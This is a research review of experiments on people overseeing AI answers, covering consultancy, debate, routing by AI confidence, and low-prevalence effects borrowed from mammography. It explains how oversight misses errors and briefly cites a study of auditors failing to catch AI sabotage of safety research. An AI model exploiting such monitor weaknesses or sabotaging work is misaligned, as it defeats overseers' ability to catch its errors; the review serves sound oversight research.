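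Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's own answer was wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. These cases made up one question in four. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from several separate replies. Some people can therefore find the right answer when the model's own answer is wrong, but they did so in only about a fifth of these 192 cases. It would be much harder with a model that was consistently wrong or competent at deceiving people.

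Half the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two answers, which amounts to a very short debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did do better on the questions where the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

People may need more than seven minutes and a chatbot, so the next experiment gave them much more time and let them research online. Each of 106 UK-based freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes researching each one, or roughly 16 hours in all. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 (again right 75% of the time), and gave new estimates. They then did their research and gave final estimates. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points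 to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People with the list got 73% right and people without it 74%. This may be due more to the quality of the lists than to the idea itself, since experts thought that only about 40% of the points would give a non-expert a useful lead. More worryingly, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This still happened after the researchers began paying $15 for each correct answer partway through the study.

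Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone checking a wrong answer about surgery, for instance, may confirm that it describes the condition and the usual operation accurately. Each confirmed detail makes the conclusion seem more reliable, even if the mistake is in a step the person never checks.

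Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, though they were recruited separately and an average of ten people could easily be off by several points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. Seeing the answers seems to have moved the scores of both weak and strong participants towards 75%, the score for accepting every answer.

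### Giving people only the cases they are better at

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Similarly, people working with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds bugs in code, did not beat CriticGPT alone. But the pairs in the review tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI system to begin with. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried to find the cases where people were better and gave them only those.

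Their task was closer to real oversight than answering exam questions is. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked whether each sentence was accurate. The majority vote of three trained fact-checkers counted as the correct answer.

The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of confidence. For example, if 30 of 40 remaining runs agreed, the confidence was 0.75.

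This AI rater got 87.7% of the sentences right. The 475 people whom the researchers recruited online averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% by majority vote when several people had rated the same sentence. The researchers then combined the two by keeping the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise using the people's majority vote. Accuracy rose to 89.3%. Only 280 sentences went to people, who got 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. The whole gain came from this difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the full set.

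The researchers tested whether AI help could make people even better at rating those 280 sentences, although the AI rater did worse on them than people did. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, with an average of 72 people in each group. The kinds of help differed mainly in how much of the AI rater's work people could see. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the ten groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

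| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the explanation and verdict did best when the AI rater was right but far worse than unaided people when it was wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. People who saw only search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided people when the AI rater was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Only this kind of help clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences.

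When the AI rater's verdict was wrong, showing it alone did not clearly lower people's accuracy, but showing it with an explanation or a confidence score did. This may be because the explanation led to the verdict, so a wrong verdict came with a plausible case for the wrong answer. The quotations were copied from real web pages, so they could be accurate and useful even when the AI rater had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. People who saw only the quotations also had to reach their own conclusion. The experiment didn't test this reasoning directly, but search results without selected quotations made no difference, so picking out the relevant passages seems to have been the useful part of the AI rater's work.

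The researchers then gave search results and quotations to a larger group of 264 people, to collect enough ratings for majority votes. Those votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy on the full set was 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the rise from the first round's 89.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates both results slightly.

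Another drawback of routing by confidence is that people never review the mistakes the AI rater makes with higher confidence. The rater made about 236 mistakes on the full set, and only about 111 of them were among the sentences that went to people. No person would see the other 125 or so. This may be acceptable when people's time is scarce.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is another way to keep people from simply following one persuasive answer, because a second AI system argues against it. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on unfamiliar technologies with 507 human judges, but the main result comes from the 92 who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading it. Accuracy barely changed among the 80 judges who questioned a single AI consultant instead, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

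Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the share who chose wrongly close to half, in some cases by dropping responses at random from the larger group. This let them count changes of mind in both directions, since a debate can mislead people as well as correct them. If nearly all judges had started out wrong, anything that changed their minds would have looked like an improvement, or like harm if nearly all had started out right.

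By these counts, debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Of the 54 judges whose first answer to the specific question was wrong, 19 switched to the right one after the debate (35%). Of the 38 whose first answer was right, only four switched to the wrong one (11%). With a consultant, 16 of 39 judges switched from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 from right to wrong (44%). We would expect such similar rates if judges tended to follow the consultant, which had to argue for the false statement half the time. Judges' average confidence also rose after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate.

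Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so the final score alone does not show that judges did better than chance. The lopsided switching is better evidence that debate helped judges reach the truth. Carro and colleagues also did not have experts check their true and false statements.

Combining several judges also helped. When the researchers grouped judges in threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another made them more confident but no more accurate.

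Earlier debate experiments had mixed results, and much of the difference seems to come from whether the judge could see the evidence. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions from QuALITY. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judges, who were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with AI debaters and hidden passages. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI systems as judges and hid nothing from them, the judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly. Debaters can quote the line of a hidden passage that settles the question, whereas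 a judge who already has the passage gets only arguments about it. The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had no text hidden from them, but they knew little about the technologies, so the debates may still have given them facts they lacked.

Debate may help a judge even without hidden text if the debater offers something the judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on a stronger AI system's solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker systems, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the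 judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique helped about as much as a full debate with rebuttals. The study covered only five pairings and involved no human judges, but its result is consistent with the benefit of quotations in the Gemini experiment.

The usual comparison with consultancy may also overstate how well debate would work in practice, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges beat a modern frontier model that chose which answer to defend. Carro and colleagues also assigned the consultant its answers, so their result does not fill that gap.

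The table lists the experiments with human judges. The column for wrong answers gives the share of the AI system's answers or arguments that were wrong.

| Experiment | Task | Judges | AI wrong | Session length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions and timed reading questions | People chatting with a model | The model's natural error rate | Time limit on reading questions | Model alone and people alone | Better than both |
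| Recchia and colleagues, chat | Law, medicine and Lojban | 192 online participants | 25% | Four questions, about 7 minutes each | Accepting every AI answer: 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Law, surgery and Lojban | 106 freelancers | 25% | 48 questions, about 20 minutes each | AI answer without a research list: 74% | 73% with the list |
| Jain and colleagues, routing | Accuracy of Gemini sentences | 475 online raters | 12% overall, 40% of those sent to people | 1 or 2 hours | AI alone: 87.7% | 89.3% |
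| Jain and colleagues, routing with quotations | Accuracy of Gemini sentences | 264 online raters | 12% overall, 40% of those sent to people | 1 or 2 hours | Routing without help: 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | True and false statements about technology | 92 online participants | 50% (one debater of two) | One debate of up to 600 words | Judges' first answers: 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | True and false statements about technology | 80 online participants | 50% | One three-round conversation | Judges' first answers: 51.3% | 48.8% |

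## How the share of errors in a test changes what people catch

In most of these oversight experiments, the AI system was wrong in 12% to 50% of cases. Problems are usually much rarer in practice. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe estimates that about 0.5% of images in a breast-screening programme show cancer.

When a smaller share of cases contain errors, there are necessarily fewer errors for an aid to help people catch. People may also judge the same case differently once they have learned that errors are rare, but only experiments can show whether they do.

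### Fewer problems to find

Suppose again that an aid adds ten percentage points to the catch rate and two to the false alarm rate, whatever the prevalence.

| Per 1,000 cases | 50% prevalence | 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a problem | 500 | 5 |
| Sound cases | 500 | 995 |
| Extra problems caught | 50 | 0.5 |
| Extra false alarms | 10 | about 20 |
| Extra false alarms per extra catch | 0.2 | about 40 |

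The last row is (1 − *p*)Δ*f* / (*p*Δ*c*), where *p* is the prevalence, Δ*c* is the aid's increase in the catch rate, and Δ*f* is its increase in the false alarm rate. This aid adds as many false alarms as catches when the prevalence is one in six, and more false alarms than catches when it is lower.

A buyer who knows the share of errors at work can correct for this effect with simple arithmetic, but the correction is valid only if people's catch and false alarm rates are the same at work as in the test.

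### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists judge the same mammograms both in a setting where cancer was rare and in one where it was common. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Radiologists had originally passed some of the cancer cases as normal, but Birdwell could see the cancer on those mammograms in retrospect.

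The researchers gave the cases invented names and record numbers and added them to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital over nine months. Each case went to one radiologist, and nobody reported noticing that a case did not belong. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the practice only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which were cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

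The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, but an average of 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), although that difference could be due to chance. The images had CAD marks in both settings, so the study does not show what effect the marks had.

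Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. It assumes that every case gives the overseer some evidence of a problem. Cases with a problem give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer flags every case whose evidence is above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and measures how well the overseer can tell the groups apart. (Medical researchers also use "sensitivity" for the catch rate, which is a different quantity.) The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive criterion means the overseer is reluctant to flag.

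If *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false alarm rate, then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.7) is about 0.52. The last two rows of the table show *d′* and *c* calculated from the published rates.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
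| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| *d′* | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *c* | +0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists were more reluctant to flag cases in the clinic, and they also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases. The evidence for the first change is much stronger. If every reading is treated as independent, the standard error is roughly 0.15 for the change in the criterion (*c*) and 0.3 for the change in discrimination (*d′*). The 0.44 shift in *c* is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the drop of about 0.4 in *d′* could be. If only the criterion had changed, radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers should have flagged about five of the 50 normal cases in the clinic. They flagged ten, so the apparent loss of discrimination depends on about five mammograms.

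A stricter cut-off can be sensible. Evans and colleagues point out that it is usually wise to be slow to report very rare events. To minimise the total harm from errors, an overseer should flag a case when the evidence favours a problem by a factor of more than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the prevalence, times the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The first term is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence at the cut-off favours a problem by a factor of *e* raised to the power *d′c*, which was about 1.2 in the clinic and 0.6 in the laboratory. The radiologists therefore acted as if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm in the clinic, but less than twice as bad in the laboratory. They changed their cut-off far less than the change in prevalence alone would have justified.

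The study's obvious weakness is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since they would expect people to try harder for what seem to be real patients. They explain that a cleaner comparison was impractical because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

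### What happens when only the prevalence changes

Laboratory studies can hold the setting fixed while varying the prevalence of abnormalities. David Gur, who led the 2004 CAD study, and his group did this in a study published in 2003, using abnormalities such as nodules and rib fractures. The area under the ROC curve barely changed.

A criterion shift alone leaves the area under the curve unchanged, so Gur's result conflicts with Evans's less than it seems to. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found changes in the readers' confidence ratings consistent with such a shift. Gur's study is therefore evidence against a loss of discrimination, but it doesn't show that radiologists catch as many cancers when cancer is rare. It also suggests that the area measured in an enriched reader study should carry over to practice better than the catch rate does.

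Expectations alone can change how people examine images. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, researchers told radiologists before each viewing how many of the images were abnormal. They told one group 9 before one viewing and 15 before another. The radiologists were no more accurate when they expected more abnormal images, but they spent longer on each image and fixed their eyes on more points. The two numbers differed by less than a factor of two, which is far smaller than the difference in the share of abnormal images between an enriched test and screening.

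The best summary of the laboratory evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches for weapons in luggage and abnormalities in medical images. Each comparison was between searches with a target in 1 to 30% of trials and searches with a target in 40 to 60%. When targets were rarer, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell whether a target was present (*d′*) differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Professionals did not clearly differ from novices.

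The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Small studies found larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the studies used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, as they do in much real screening. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that people who search for rare things become reluctant to report them, while their ability to recognise them stays about the same.

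Many laboratories also tell participants after every answer whether they were right, which few workplaces do. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts with this kind of feedback and warn that such studies may overestimate the effect in workplaces. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells adjusted their criterion only when they received feedback. But the radiologists in Evans's clinic had no immediate feedback and still missed more cancers, probably because they had learned from years of work that cancer is rare.

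Without feedback, people can instead start to include more borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in experiments where people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale. It has not appeared reliably in visual search, but checking AI answers for being "misleading" is closer to sorting than to searching. People doing that work might start to flag trivial faults when serious ones become rare.

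### When people also have an aid

An aid might reduce the prevalence effect by pointing out problems people no longer expect, but it might also worsen it if people stop looking wherever the aid marks nothing. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found some evidence for both in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*.

Researchers pasted images of tumours into real mammograms and trained volunteers to find them, using 24 people in each experiment. Tumours were common in one condition and rare in the other. The aid was a red box that surrounded the tumour in 60% of the images that had one, marked the wrong place in 20%, and did not appear in the other 20%. It also appeared on about a quarter of the images without a tumour.

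In the first pair of experiments, people looked for one particular cancer, which appeared in 50% of the images when it was common and 2% when it was rare. In the second pair, they looked for several kinds of masses, half of them benign. Masses appeared in 50% of those images when they were common and 4% when they were rare, so cancers appeared in 25% and 2%. The table's figures for people using the aid are averages, weighted by how often each kind of box appeared.

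| | Cancers missed, targets common | Cancers missed, targets rare | False alarms, targets common | False alarms, targets rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of cancer, no aid | 0.7% | 10.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| One kind of cancer, with aid | 0.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Several kinds of masses, no aid | 8.5% | 20.0% | 11% | 13% |
| Several kinds of masses, with aid | 8.9% | 9.9% | 32% | 36% |

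When people looked for one kind of cancer, the aid did not reduce misses overall at either prevalence. But when cancer was rare, people missed only 5.6% of the cancers inside a box and 25.8% of those on images with no box, compared with 10.2% without any aid. When cancer was common, they missed only 1.7% of the cancers on images with no box, so a test at 50% prevalence would have given almost no sign of the danger at low prevalence.

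With several kinds of masses, a test in which masses were common would have been misleading in the opposite direction, because the aid barely changed the share of cancers missed when masses were common but roughly halved it when they were rare. Per 1,000 images at the low prevalence, the aid would find two more cancers and add about 220 false alarms. Some of those false alarms may be due to the particular volunteers, since another group using the aid when masses were common had false alarm rates of only 7 to 11%. Different volunteers also worked with and without the aid, so both comparisons are weaker than if the same people had done both.

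*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram and kept the prevalence at 10%. Its 152 participants were more willing to report a cancer when the message suggested one, whether or not the image contained one. Their criterion differed strongly between images with and without such a message, but *d′* did not clearly differ. Participants relied on the aid most when it labelled every image, using "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when it found nothing, instead of showing no message for those images. In one of the four versions, people missed more cancers with an alert than without one, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

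An alert changes how likely a reader should think cancer is, much as information about prevalence does. Patterson and Kunar's aid gave an alert for two-thirds of the cancers and one-third of the normal images. At 10% prevalence, an alert therefore raised the chance of cancer from 10% to 18%, and the lack of one lowered it to about 5%. At the same alert rates, 67% of alerts would be right in a test with 50% cancers, but only 1% would be right at 0.5% prevalence. People who learn to trust alerts in the test would therefore have good reason to ignore most of them at work.

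How readily an aid gives alerts also affects what people catch. Three radiologists in Stockholm read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without an AI aid and six weeks later with one. Nobody told them what share were cancers. Without the aid, they caught 81% of the cancers and raised false alarms for 33% of the healthy women. The radiologists who originally read the same mammograms in ordinary screening had caught 61% and raised false alarms for 2%. With the aid, whose alert threshold was set to match ordinary screening, the three radiologists caught 75% and raised false alarms for 14%.

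The aid reduced the catch rate in this test, but perhaps mainly because it moved the radiologists back towards their ordinary screening habits. In a clinic, where radiologists already have those habits, it might not reduce catches at all. By the same formulas, *d′* was about 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the unaided test, the reverse of what Evans found. This may be because the radiologists in the test had no earlier images or patient histories to consult. So discrimination can differ between clinic and laboratory for reasons other than prevalence, but the criterion moved in the same direction in both studies.

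### Tests in which the AI system is wrong half the time

Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They fixed its share of wrong answers at 50% to make it comparable with debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong and a judge who knows nothing has a 50% chance of being right. Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the 50% share in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by running each consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

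There are good statistical reasons to make half the answers in a test wrong. A judge who accepts everything scores 50%, so a higher score must come from telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also need fewer judgements to study how people handle mistakes. Observing 50 mistakes takes 100 judgements, compared with 5,000 for a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

People at work more often face a system that is usually right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy but without the forced errors. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained on human feedback might be right more than half the time.

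The hypothetical judge below answers two-choice questions and switches to the other answer whenever the AI system's answer seems wrong. The last column assumes the judge becomes more reluctant to reject answers but keeps the same *d′*.

| | AI wrong 50% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time, same judge | AI wrong 5% of the time, more reluctant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 60% | 60% | 29% |
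| Right answers rejected | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 79% | 92% |
| Accuracy from accepting everything | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The judge raises the AI system's accuracy by 20 points in the test but lowers it at work. A judge who overrules the system improves accuracy only if the system's share of wrong answers is above *F*/(*F* + *H*), which is 25% for the judge in the first two columns. A flag can still be useful below that point if it leads to a second check instead of reversing the answer.

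A judge who simply follows the consultant scores 50% in the experiment, but would score 95% with a system that is right 95% of the time. People's accuracy in consultancy should therefore be higher at work than in the experiments, and debate's lead over consultancy should shrink. However, people should probably catch a smaller share of the wrong answers at work. In Khan's experiments, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but those consultants argued for wrong answers half the time. At work, a persuasive system that was usually right could make people more accurate overall but worse at noticing its mistakes.

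Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to deployment conditions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI judges. They tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses its own answer. The consultant was equally convincing to the judges whether its answer was right or wrong, and such judges can be as accurate as the consultant without providing any oversight.

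The same reasoning applies to experiments with planted errors. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the AI ratings that experts checked were wrong. The experts caught 44% of the errors, with a 10% false alarm rate. Those rates give a *d′* of about 1.1 and a criterion of +0.7, so the experts were already reluctant to flag. If errors fell to 1% and the criterion rose by as much as it did between Evans's laboratory and clinic, the catch rate would drop to about 28% and the false alarm rate to 4%. Among 1,000 ratings, the experts would then catch about three of the ten errors, with 42 false alarms. The search experiments suggest a shift in this direction, but its size here is a guess borrowed from mammography.

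Serious misconduct by an AI system should be much rarer than ordinary mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors began by assuming that half the cases involved sabotage. The researchers calculated that if sabotage occurred in 1% of cases, only 1.6% of flags would be correct, even with auditors behaving exactly as they had in the test.

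Almost all the evidence on behaviour comes from images, however, and reading an argument or a program is a different task. The best reason to expect a similar effect there is that it also appears when people compare faces. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity cards, found that people were worse at spotting mismatched photos when mismatches were rare. Again, their criterion for reporting a mismatch became stricter, while their ability to tell mismatches from matches changed much less.

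A test with many errors could also understate how much a good aid helps. People who know that half the programs they review contain bugs will search hard without help, so an automated critic has less to add. At work, where they have stopped expecting bugs, the critic could help more, as the red box did in one of Kunar's two comparisons. This requires an aid with few false alarms. If 0.5% of cases contain a problem, an aid that catches two-thirds of problems and flags 1% of sound cases is right in a quarter of its alerts, compared with 1% for Patterson and Kunar's aid, so people would have much less reason to ignore it.

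Another option is to raise the share of errors in the cases people see. When Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the AI rater was unsure, the rater was wrong on 40% of them, compared with 12% of the full set. This kind of routing keeps errors common enough for people to expect them.

Adding more overseers is less reliable. Majority votes helped in the experiments by Jain and by Carro, but *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how they can fail when problems are rare. It reanalyses data from students who sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven missed even more. Voting removes random errors, but here most people made the same error for the same reason. Even if three people judged independently,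 and each had a 49% chance of spotting a problem, a majority of them would spot it slightly less than 49% of the time.

Epping and colleagues had more success in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. This fits *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review by Wolfe. Most of the remedies that Wolfe's group had tried in the laboratory failed, but a burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback seemed to help.

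Such remedies mostly move the criterion back, so they can also bring back the false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people who received exaggerated reports of the cancers they had missed then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

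## Who does the judging, on which cases, and against what comparison

Even a test with a realistic share of errors measures particular people judging particular cases, against a comparison that the researchers chose.

### Why a few judges leave the average uncertain

Suppose an aid raises people's catch rate by ten points on average, but some people gain much more than others. A study that happens to recruit people who gain a lot will overstate the average benefit. Testing the same people on more cases would measure their gains more precisely but would not correct the overestimate.

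If researchers draw *R* readers and *C* cases at random, and every reader judges every case with and without the aid, the variance of the measured average benefit is roughly

*a*/*R* + *b*/*C* + *e*/(*RC*)

Here *a* is the variance of the true benefit between readers, and *b* is its variance between cases. The remainder, *e*, covers benefits specific to one reader on one case and readers' inconsistency from day to day. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms, but the first shrinks only with more readers.

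For example, if 95% of readers gain between zero and 20 points, the standard deviation across readers is about five points, so *a* is 25. The table shows the standard error of the average benefit, in percentage points, using invented values of 400 for *b* and 1,600 for *e*. It covers only cases that contain a problem.

| | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 readers | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
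| 36 readers | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With nine readers, the standard error cannot fall below 5/√9, or about 1.7 points, however many cases each reader judges. A measured benefit of ten points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 14 at best. Nine is an ordinary number of readers. The cancer-enriched mammography study with images from 220 women had nine, as did a comparison of clinical and laboratory reading by David Gur's group.

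*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of scan. It calculates how many cases a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. A study with six radiologists would need 170 cases and one with five would need 213, but with three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

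Researchers need fewer cases if they ask only how these particular readers perform. A study with five readers would then need 126 cases instead of 213, but the result would apply only to those five. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often publish studies without saying whether the results apply beyond the readers tested.

### The same aid can help some readers and hinder others

An average near zero may mean that an aid does nothing, or that its gains and losses cancel out. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for cancelling effects in data from an earlier British study of the ImageChecker, the CAD system that the FDA approved in 1998. Fifty readers, 30 of them radiologists, had each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without CAD. The original study found no significant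 change in the catch rate or the false alarm rate.

Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's discriminating ability by subtracting their false alarm rate from their catch rate, both without CAD. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers' catch rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers' catch rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower (3.4 to 25.7).

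The software had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones. Good readers may have taken a missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer. The same group had run separate experiments with many cancers that CAD failed to mark correctly. Radiologists in those experiments caught fewer cancers with CAD than without it.

If these effects are real, the same product could raise cancer detection in one clinic and lower it in another. Suppose a quarter of cancers are difficult, as in the test, and CAD changes nothing for the other combinations of reader and cancer. With CAD, the detection rate would rise by 1.2 percentage points in a clinic staffed by readers like the 44 and fall by 3.6 points in a clinic staffed by readers like the six. The average across all 50 readers would be a gain of 0.6 points, which a study of this size could easily report as no effect.

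However, the 14.5-point loss amounts to about 13 of 89 readings, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the data. Regression to the mean may also explain the loss, because some of the six probably scored high partly by luck and would have done worse on any second reading. Without CAD, the six caught 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. If that lead was entirely luck, it would account for about 11 of the 14.5 points.

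Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that regression to the mean mattered much, because discriminating ability was not clearly related to the catch rate. An earlier analysis of the same study, which AuntMinnieEurope covered in 2008, is also somewhat at odds with their result. In that analysis, more discriminating readers were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks, although resisting an incorrect mark is not quite the same as noticing an unmarked cancer.

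In a much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. When the researchers measured unaided skill and the AI's benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, a pattern that regression to the mean can produce. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer significant. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and experience with AI tools also did not predict who would gain.

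The benefit still varied between radiologists. After a correction meant to remove chance variation, the half who gained most reduced their average error by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, while the other half increased theirs by 0.36. So an aid can probably help one workforce and harm another, but it is much less certain that the best readers are the ones harmed. A hospital probably can't tell from its radiologists' CVs which of them an aid would help. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the aid on cases like those the hospital sees.

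The choice of cases can also reverse the result. In the same study, AI predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8. If an aid made only these two kinds of prediction, it would increase average error once more than about 4% of them were off by more than 80 points. Researchers who fill a test with cases on which the AI fails could easily exceed that share, even if the AI rarely fails in practice.

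### Crowd workers, students and experts

Experiments on overseeing AI often have far more judges than reader studies do, because researchers can recruit online, and a large online sample solves the problem of a small pool. Jain and colleagues had 475 people rate Gemini's sentences in their first round. With that many people, if benefits varied between them with a standard deviation of five points, the part of the standard error that comes from those differences would be only 0.2 points.

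But the formula applies only if the participants are a random draw from the people of interest. Jain and colleagues recruited from a pool screened for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. For their chat experiment, Recchia and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 97% on the recruitment platform, and replaced those who rushed or failed too many comprehension questions. Their averages describe fairly careful online workers, and recruiting more such workers would not show how well a lawyer or a professional fact-checker would do with the same aid.

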